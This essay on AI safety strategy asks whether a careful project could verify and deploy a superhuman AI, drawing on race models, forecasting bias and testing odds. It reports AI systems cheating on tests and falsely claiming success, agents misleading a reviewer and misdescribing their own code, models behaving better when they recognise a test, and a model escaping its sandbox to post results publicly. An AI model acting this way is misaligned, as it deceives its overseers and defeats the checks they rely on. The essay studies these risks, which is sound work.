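A helper can ruin this plan without being treacherous. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing some other objective. They argue that the research could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

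In their model, each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, people deploy the new generation, which then helps assess its own successor. The estimate requires judgments that people make badly and that no experiment can settle in time. Researchers can't test a superhuman system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about that system.

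Human scientists make such misjudgments too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting their mistakes this way, because they might discover a mistake through a catastrophe.

They also expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Developers train AIs on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Some will be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Humans may eventually be unable to follow the arguments for aligning a superhuman system.

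Even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion if people combine the results incorrectly. In one example from the paper, an AI writes ten papers, each offering evidence that its successor is safe. If people treat the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave, a flaw in that theory undermines all of them. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions. Dung and Mai raise the same problem for safety techniques that share weaknesses.

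AI systems already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can usually catch such behavior in code, but would find it much harder to catch in an argument about whether a superhuman system has the right goals.

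Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors could be fatal, but none of this shows that they will be. The paper also suggests remedies, such as breaking hard judgments into smaller ones that people can check. A pessimist would have to believe that one of the remedies will work before the project's deadline.

### Automated researchers and known failures

We now have some direct evidence of how well AI does alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then gave agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed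 measure of success).

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one GPU to apply it. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the problem, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities. The researchers also hid one test for each problem from the agents.

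The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. The leading method for each problem also improved scores on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

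Another experiment comes closer to what a careful project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the agent was scored on the same kind of simulated audit whose results it was trying to improve. The two models were also only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158), so the experiment is evidence about one small step between generations.

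AI can already do useful alignment work quickly and cheaply on known problems, but unknown problems have no test to score the work against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't improve a model on a failure without a test, and that some failures may be too new or too rare to have one. They first claimed in the paper's title that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, and later changed the title to limit the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

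Success on known failures could still be evidence about unknown ones if they shared a cause. A method that made a model more honest in general might also prevent kinds of dishonesty that nobody had thought to test. The hidden tests support this a little, since the methods worked on questions they weren't tuned for. But each hidden test measured the same kind of failure as the visible ones, and training against only one test didn't generalise well. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can make another worse. They could reject methods that did this among their ten problems, but no one could reject a method for worsening a failure that nobody is measuring.

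The agents' conduct is another reason for caution. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, as a more determined agent might.

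Automating research helps a project meet a deadline only if it speeds up nearly all of the work. Suppose alignment needs thirty years of work and the project has two. If AI did 90% of that work instantly, the remaining 10% would still take three years. The work most likely to remain is the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

Rivals can use automated researchers too. Anthropic has released the software from the Chen experiment for anyone to use. Such tools raise the rescue rate only if the project uses them better than its rivals do, or if it has time to use them and its rivals won't take that time.

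## Whether one's own project can expect better odds than others

A better organisation might get more out of the same tools than its rivals do. Some engineers build things that have to work where nobody can repair them. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist who worked alongside such engineers, describes their work on guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and on a package of sensors and electronics that had to operate inside the sun's corona. The physicist thinks the comparison reflects badly on OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI. If those groups fail because they don't work like these engineers, a project that did would have an advantage.

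Several moderate advantages could add up to a large one. The pessimist in this dispute starts at odds of 19 to 1 against success. Suppose the careful project differs from an ordinary company in six ways, and each one doubles its odds of success. Together they multiply the odds by 64, which raises the chance of success from 5% to about 77%. But all six differences must be real, each must still help when the project already has the others, and the project must keep them all when it is in a hurry.

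### Six requirements for a good project

Yudkowsky had long complained that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no AGI project to join. When another researcher asked what a good project would need, Yudkowsky listed six requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI released in May 2022. He described several levels of performance for each requirement, from "token" upwards.

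| Requirement | What counts as adequate | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everybody in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | A board that undoes safety measures or gives the AI away |
| Research closure | All staff accept secrecy and learn only what they need to know | Publications that help others build a misaligned AI |
| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort | Spies who copy the AI and run it without safeguards |
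| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm first and have a long-run goal that serves everyone | Owners who use a working AI badly |
| Alignment mindset | Someone able to invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority | A fatal flaw that nobody notices in time |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Having to choose between safety and losing the race |

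Yudkowsky's secrecy requirements follow from his expectation that the project would have to spend at least a year with an AI that it could not yet safely use for even a minimal pivotal act. During that time, anyone with a copy could strip out the safeguards, run the AI at full power and destroy the world. He thought leaked ideas would be almost as dangerous as leaked code, because they could let somebody build a misaligned version with a tenth of the labour. Companies still seem to be far from meeting these requirements. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), leading AI research in the United States is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party.

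In its 2017 strategy summary, MIRI said it did not believe any existing project met all the conditions, though it saw various ways they could. Yudkowsky guessed that "it might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind sealed off part of its research, secured it, put trustworthy people in command of it and somehow acquired the right mindset. He placed this where an S-shaped curve of success starts to rise, so he was far from predicting that such a project would probably succeed. He thought OpenAI was further behind. These judgements are nine years old, and both companies have changed a great deal since.

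Only one of the six requirements, the alignment mindset, directly concerns aligning the AI. Closure, security and resources protect the project's lead, which gives it time. Trustworthy command stops managers from wasting that time or overruling the people who know best. The commitment to the common good mostly affects what the owners do with an AI that already obeys them. A project could therefore keep its secrets, stay two years ahead and mean well, and still switch on a misaligned system because none of its members understood the problem deeply enough.

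The six doublings look optimistic because Yudkowsky presents the list as things a good project needs, and failure on one can cancel success on the others. For example, a brilliant technical leader can't save a project whose code has been stolen. He adds that merging a secretive project with a leaky one produces a leaky project.

Even a company that accepts such a list may not give it enough attention. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* argues that this kind of adequacy has to be among an organisation's top three priorities, and predicts that if it is only in the top seven, the work won't get done and the organisation will end up causing a catastrophe. That is one writer's judgement, but a race could easily push such work down a company's priorities.

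### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team has a capability, c, which is how quickly it could build a powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

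A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that if e is 0.4, the team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. The danger also depends on the number of teams, what they know about one another's capabilities, and how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

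Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, its safety level is

s = Δ / e

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would then have only about a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome it values half as much as its own success, which is worth the same to it, so it has no reason to reduce its safety. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost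 0.4 to the second team and losing only 0.35, so the leader's attempt to be safer would let a more dangerous team win.

If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the same formula gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster.

The leader's good character has no effect on this result. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the limit on the leader's safety depends only on what would tempt the second team. A leader with no enmity would still have to choose a safety level of 0.6.

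A pessimist probably expects rivals worse than those in the model, who at least know how dangerous their AI is. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger will take no precautions, whatever the leader does. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then stay ahead only by keeping its safety level down to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70%. A project that thinks its rivals are more reckless therefore has to accept less safety itself to stay ahead.

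Armstrong and colleagues also average over teams with random capabilities. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
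| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity or more teams makes every case in the table worse. Less intuitively, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

The risk also rises when skill matters less relative to skipping precautions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.2, while full safety still reduces a team's speed by 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 93% risk of disaster when they know each other's capabilities. This is close to the pessimist's 95%, although any team in the model could make its AI perfectly safe by giving up enough speed. A careful project that plans to win would still face pressure to skip precautions, because in this model the pressure acts on whichever team wins. This weakens the advantage that a careful project ought to have when the pessimism is about people rather than technology.

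Alignment may be harder in reality than in the model, since full precautions might not be enough. If they worked only half the time, the leader in the first example would have a 30% chance of success instead of 60%. The model also leaves out safety work that makes an AI more useful and so doesn't slow development. It does give excellent odds to a team whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity, because that team can take every precaution and still win.

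### Rivals' reasons to cut corners

A project could also improve its odds by giving its rivals less reason to fear losing. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every company pledges half of the prize to causes that its rivals value as much as winning, the effective enmity in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.25. That is less than the leader's lead of 0.3, so the leader can take full precautions and the risk disappears.

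A project planning a pivotal act has much less to offer. It intends to stop every other builder, and rivals who learn of this have good reason to see its victory as a disaster. It could promise to use its power only once and share the benefits, but the promise would only help if rivals believed it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner of even a commercial race might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge.

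Newer models differ on how much fear of a catastrophe would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it makes no difference. Each player compares deploying first with being beaten, and because a catastrophe would hurt both players whoever caused it, the harm cancels out of the comparison. Both then deploy early, as if there were no risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from Fudenberg and Koh. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. If they are right, a pessimist who could persuade the other builders of the forecast might not need a pivotal act.

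Fudenberg and Koh also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams are safer when they know less. Each team in that older model chooses only once, while firms that are trying to hold back together need to know whether the other is keeping its side. Yudkowsky's requirements call for a great deal of secrecy, which protects the project from thieves but could also make rivals hurry because they think it is further ahead than it is.

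### When the emergency takes away the time

In the 2021 chat in which he called the obstacles technical, Yudkowsky described several ways a leading project could lose control of events. Foreign intelligence services might steal its code, and one might pass it on to companies that would run it. The builders might also fear this so much that they push ahead too fast, expecting an arms race if they wait, and he thought everybody would die in that case too.

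A careful project has a reason to stop others only if rivals are close behind, since otherwise it could spend ten years on alignment. But if rivals are that close, the project loses the time in which its care would have produced a better system, and it becomes more like the companies it doesn't trust.

Yudkowsky wanted the project to have a two-year lead and thought it would need at least one of those years before it could safely use its AI for even a minimal act, which leaves at most a year to spare. A project with a six-month lead would have to act before its system was ready.

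A pessimist can avoid the dilemma if the danger is certain but still far away. A project that was ten years ahead of everyone else, and sure that the others would eventually catch up, would have a reason to act and enough time to act well. Yudkowsky described a worldwide project that could spend ten extra years on alignment, but he labelled it "unrealistic".

The project might instead use AI to do ten years of research in one. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race shortens the time people have with AI systems at each level of capability, so those systems contribute less safety research before more dangerous ones replace them. People who race are betting that less AI labour in total will be enough.

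A hurried project would keep some advantages, such as an honest board and a locked server room, because they take no extra time. But it would need time to search for flaws that nobody has thought of and to invent ways to fix them. If haste removed two of the six doublings, the lead and the alignment mindset, the project's chance of success would fall from 77% to about 46%.

### How founders rate their own chances

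These figures also depend on who is judging the project. Members of a project usually know more about it than outsiders, but they have chosen to work there. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a May 1985 survey of people in a similar position, 2,994 Americans who had recently started, bought or otherwise acquired a business. The median owner had been running it for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. Each owner rated, from 0 to 10 out of 10, the chances that their own business would succeed and then the chances of "any business like yours".

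The owners rated their own businesses' chances at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third rated their own chances at 10 out of 10. Cooper and colleagues compared each owner's two answers and found that 68% expected to do better than similar businesses, 27% expected to do equally well, and only 5% expected to do worse. Any one owner might have been right, but a group this large and varied should do about as well, on average, as similar businesses.

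Earlier studies suggested that between 50% and 71% of businesses close or change hands within five years. These figures are not exact failure rates, because an owner may sell a successful shop. The survey also left "succeeding" undefined. The gap between the two answers is better evidence of bias because the same person gave both, presumably with the same idea of success in mind.

Well-prepared owners were hardly more confident than other owners. Cooper and colleagues checked nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital. Together, these explained about 1% of the variation in how owners rated their own chances, and about 2% of the variation in how much better they expected to do than others. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the attractions of an option once they have committed to it.

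The bias was large, but far too small to explain a confident planner's estimate. Going from 5.9 to 8.1 out of 10 roughly triples the odds. If members of an ordinary AI project made the same mistake, they would estimate a true 5% chance at about 13%. Someone who claims 80% must either have a project that really is different or be making a much larger mistake.

Judging one's own alignment mindset is especially difficult. Yudkowsky thought people with only ordinary caution might be unable to recognise anything deeper, and would tend not to realise they lacked it. So a project's leaders may sincerely believe they have the right mindset when they don't. He also wrote that, as of 2017, meeting this requirement essentially meant trusting him or Nate Soares, though he wouldn't rule out a project led by another researcher, Paul Christiano. He may have been right, but outsiders who lack the mindset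 can't easily check, and leaders of other projects could nominate themselves just as sincerely. To his credit, Yudkowsky didn't claim that a project he directed would probably succeed.

### Inside and outside views

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explain in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) how people can become overconfident without being vain. Decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They take an "inside view", which means they base their forecast on the plan and the scenarios they can imagine, and neglect the statistics of similar efforts. An "outside view" starts from those statistics.

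Kahneman had made this mistake himself. He once belonged to a team writing a curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Similar teams had taken seven to ten years, and some had given up. His team took eight years. He recalls in McKinsey Quarterly that the colleague who knew about the other teams rated their own team slightly below average. Kahneman thinks that rating was accurate only by luck, but he says the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if people choose the right group for comparison.

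Lovallo and Kahneman later turned this into a procedure, which *The outside view* quotes. Planners choose a class of similar past efforts, find out how those went, and then judge where their own project falls in the range of outcomes. Lovallo and Kahneman concede that choosing the class is partly an art.

It is hard to identify a reference class for a project about to run the first superhuman AI. Another McKinsey Quarterly article argues that one exists even for ground-breaking inventions. In the 1970s the music company EMI bet heavily on the newly invented CT scanner, despite having little experience of selling medical equipment, and the article says EMI learned this lesson the hard way. There had never been a CT scanner before, but companies had entered unfamiliar markets. A superhuman AI could similarly be classed as a complicated machine on its first run, or as a security system facing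 an intelligent attacker. These classes would give very different odds, and nobody has a record of earlier superhuman systems to help choose between them.

The pessimist's 5% therefore comes from arguments about how AI systems learn and how companies behave, not from a statistic like the one Kahneman's colleague had. An outside view can't confirm it. But a pessimist who accepts 5% for AI projects in general should start with 5% for their own, and adjust it only as far as the evidence that their project differs allows.

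### Choosing the plan that looks best

Even people with no bias towards their own project will tend to overrate the plan they choose. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens whenever people estimate the value of several options with some error and pick the one with the highest estimate, because that option's error is likely to be in its favour. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

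Suppose a pessimist estimates the chances of ten plans for building a safe superhuman AI, each of which really has a 5% chance of success. Suppose also that the errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An error of one standard deviation then multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, so a 5% plan might easily look like a 2% or 12% plan.

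The log-odds of a 5% chance are −2.94. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the best-looking plan appears to have log-odds of about −1.40, or a 20% chance. The pessimist would therefore judge that plan four times as likely to succeed as it is, even though it is no better than the other nine. If the errors were twice as large, which seems possible when people are judging something that has never happened, the best-looking plan would appear to have a 53% chance.

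Selection can also act on projects. Suppose ten careful projects each judge their own system and switch it on only if it seems safe enough. The first to go ahead is likely to be one whose errors made its system look safer than it was, even if all ten are equally honest. Researchers and donors add to this effect when they support the project that looks best to them.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what people know about the options as a group. They call the result "disciplined skepticism". For example, suppose a typical project has a 5% chance of success, real differences between projects are about as large as the errors in judging them, and one project appears to have an 80% chance. The correction moves the estimate halfway back toward 5% in log-odds, to about 31%. The evidence for the project still counts, because 31%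 is about six times the typical chance.

The correction should be smaller if projects really differ a lot. Smith and Winkler revised some of their simulated figures in 2007, and in the revised figures the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A project that is far better than the others will probably come first on merit. To justify a smaller correction, a planner needs evidence of such a large difference from a source other than the estimates they are trying to correct.

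### Comparison with worse forecasts

Pessimists running a project may also lose their sense of what counts as a large risk. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk about how a company might align a very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. In his scenario, the company fears that somebody else's AI will cause a catastrophe if it doesn't use its own. He later added a preface to the transcript, saying his attitude in the talk had been "way too blasé". He thought that if laboratories deployed such an AI within ten years under a plan like his, there was something like a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover, which he called "objectively unacceptable".

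He gave two reasons for having lost sight of this. His estimate of the danger had once been much higher, so 10% to 20% felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with more pessimistic people, which got him into the habit of explaining why a plan was more likely to work than they thought. He noticed the mistake mainly after talking to Ryan Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies.

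Shlegeris was correcting his attitude to the number and did not say that the number was wrong. The attitude can still affect a project's outcome, because it influences when people decide that a system is safe enough to run. Someone who expects a 95% chance of disaster sees a system with a 50% chance as a great improvement, and may stop checking once the risk is down to 20%. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues think government officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

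Shlegeris mainly suggested lowering the risk by going slower at the end. He would feel substantially safer if companies spread the automation of research over ten years instead of letting the economy grow explosively within one. He thought people might aim for an overall risk of about 1%. A project racing to act before its rivals has given up this slower schedule.

### Whether some teams really are better

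A planner can fairly object that shopkeepers are a poor guide to AI researchers. Retailers made up 46% of Cooper and colleagues' sample, and the researchers note that some specialised groups, such as high-technology firms, seemed much more likely to survive. The owners also faced no penalty for a careless survey answer. A project full of people who worry about alignment might examine its own work much more harshly.

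This may be true, but the owners flattered themselves even though they were realistic about others. They gave similar businesses only moderately favourable odds, 5.9 out of 10, but gave their own 8.1. A pessimist could likewise be realistic about every other laboratory and still be too optimistic about their own.

The planner's better reply is that teams differ enormously in ability. The survey is consistent with this, since its nine measures of preparation came from research in which better-prepared owners generally did better. However, the survey found that owners' confidence could not be used to tell who was well prepared. A project may therefore be as good as its members think, but their confidence is very little evidence of it.

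Outsiders can judge other engineers by whether the things they built work. A careful AI project has no track record with superhuman systems, so it needs evidence about the system it is about to switch on.

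## What could verify a system before it is used

A project can gather evidence that its system is aligned by testing it, reading its reasoning and examining its internal workings. The results count as verification if a misaligned system would be much less likely than an aligned one to produce them, and they can then overturn even a very pessimistic starting estimate. This would make premise 3 of the critics' argument false, because that premise says a hurried project has nothing to offset the general reasons for pessimism.

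### How strong a test has to be

Suppose a pessimist gives a system a 5% chance of being aligned. Out of 2,000 such systems, 100 would be aligned and 1,900 misaligned. If 95% of aligned systems and 50% of misaligned ones pass a safety test, 95 aligned systems and 950 misaligned ones pass. A system that passes therefore has about a 9% chance of being aligned. If 5% of misaligned systems passed instead of 50%, 95 of each kind would pass, and the chance would be 50%.

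Bayes' rule gives the same answers more directly:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned systems that pass ÷ share of misaligned systems that pass)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The pessimist starts at odds of 1 to 19 and needs odds of 9 to 1 to reach a 90% chance, so the ratio has to be 171. If 95% of aligned systems pass, then only about 1 in 180 misaligned systems can pass.

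| Misaligned systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of alignment after a pass, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 20 | 19 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 80 | 76 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 180 | 171 | 90% | 99% |

It would be hard to show that a test is as strict as the last one in the table. Builders could train some models to be misaligned on purpose and count how many the test catches. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 180, they would need it to catch about 540 in a row. Those models would also have to hide their misalignment as well as a superhuman system would, and nobody knows how to make a realistic copy of a system that doesn't exist yet.

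A strict test also doesn't make a system aligned. A system with a 5% chance of being aligned would pass the strictest test in the table only about 5% of the time. After a failure, the project would have to start again while its rivals caught up. If each attempt independently had the same 5% chance, the project would need 15 attempts for an even chance of getting an aligned system that passed. A two-year lead would allow about seven weeks per attempt. So a planner can reasonably trust a system that has passed such a test, but needs a separate reason to expect the project to build one in time.

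### Systems that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to risk thresholds that depend partly on test results. A misaligned system that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over.

Even a small number of such systems would limit what testing can show. Suppose 1 misaligned system in 10 can recognise any test and pass it. Even if the test catches all the others, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, and a pass raises the pessimist's 5% probability of alignment to at most 34%. If every misaligned system can do this, the ratio is 1 or less, and a pass is no evidence of alignment.

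Further tests help only if they catch misaligned systems that the earlier ones missed. Passing two independent tests, each with a ratio of 19, would raise the chance of alignment from 5% to 95%. If the same misaligned systems pass both, the chance stays at about 50% after the second test.

Current models already recognise many tests as tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. OpenAI has since written that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

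Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its models during simulated audits. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each audit, and a second AI scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. The second AI judged that it had in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The internal readings revealed awareness that might not have been visible from behaviour alone, but they also make the audit scores harder to trust.

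A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

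peralice also came close to missing some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat almost never in most of the other environments, and peralice at first blamed the few recorded cases on faulty grading. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI behaved worse in a safety test than in similar situations from real use, whereas the findings above fit the usual worry that models behave better in tests. The test measured whether models respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across the six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

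This may be because the models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed it correctly. When they thought the test was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions hidden in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested did not significantly change its score, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed it substantially.

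Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models and could match test cases to real ones only roughly. Still, their result means that builders can't correct a score simply by assuming it is too high. It also suggests that a later, more capable model could score higher even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same, because it would probably identify the purpose of a test more often.

A careful project would probably have this problem too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the limits of fixed tests, and Infobae reports from it that each generation of OpenAI's models recognises tests more easily than the last. Newer models can therefore recognise a test environment that seemed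 realistic to earlier ones. If awareness generally grows with capability, this part of the transfer premise is true, and a superhuman system would be the hardest to test.

### Whether results from weaker systems carry over

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" gives a reason to doubt even a test that the system can't recognise. Item 10 points out that builders can't train a dangerous system by letting it act and penalising it whenever it kills people. They have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm, then hope it still behaves well once it is stronger. Yudkowsky thinks a system would have to be very weak to meet that condition, because one much smarter than its operators may be dangerous even if they only look at its outputs.

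Builders can't practise the real task either. Nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice (item 11), so the system has to do the job in conditions its training never included.

Yudkowsky adds in item 12 that a more intelligent system has new options in the world and new ways of thinking. These may create new problems or bring back ones that builders thought they had fixed. His example in item 13 is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after this one. Builders could try to provoke those problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee them all, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

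Suppose builders are 90% sure that a safe, weaker version of their system is aligned, and think its alignment has a 50% chance of surviving the increase in capability. They should then be only about 45% sure that the version they plan to use is aligned.

But these items show only that good results *might* not carry over. The even chance in that example is a guess. Yudkowsky estimates that about half of the problems are still to come, but he presents that figure as what someone would guess if they knew nothing else. Models far short of superintelligence already behave differently when they classify a situation as a test, which looks like an early form of the problem in item 13. Researchers can therefore study it while mistakes are still survivable.

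In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both undetected and present throughout their behaviour. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Each of these alone supports only a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

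Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Three independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise even the pessimist's 5% to about 87%. The combined evidence would be much weaker if one hidden flaw could make all three misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that this could happen if its models recognise tests more often than it thinks, if they have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, or if their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. The last possibility is close to Yudkowsky's item 12.

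The case also starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much harm in secret. A system able to stop every other AI developer probably could, so a planner can't use this part of the case for a superhuman system. Evidence from today's models is still evidence about their near successors.

### What checks caught and missed in 2026

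*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes how an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers, so their good behaviour was partly due to a lack of persistence.

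OpenAI's original tests missed the failures, but it noticed them because it was monitoring a limited group of users, and it suspended access. It then built new tests from the failures and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. When it replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Results on the new tests therefore carried over to real use, at least for the kinds of failure the tests were built from.

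Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a developer who repeatedly patches the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch makes the system look better without showing what the next generation will do. Learning from failures is also poorly suited to a pivotal act, because OpenAI's new tests came from failures that did little damage, and a failed pivotal act could do much more.

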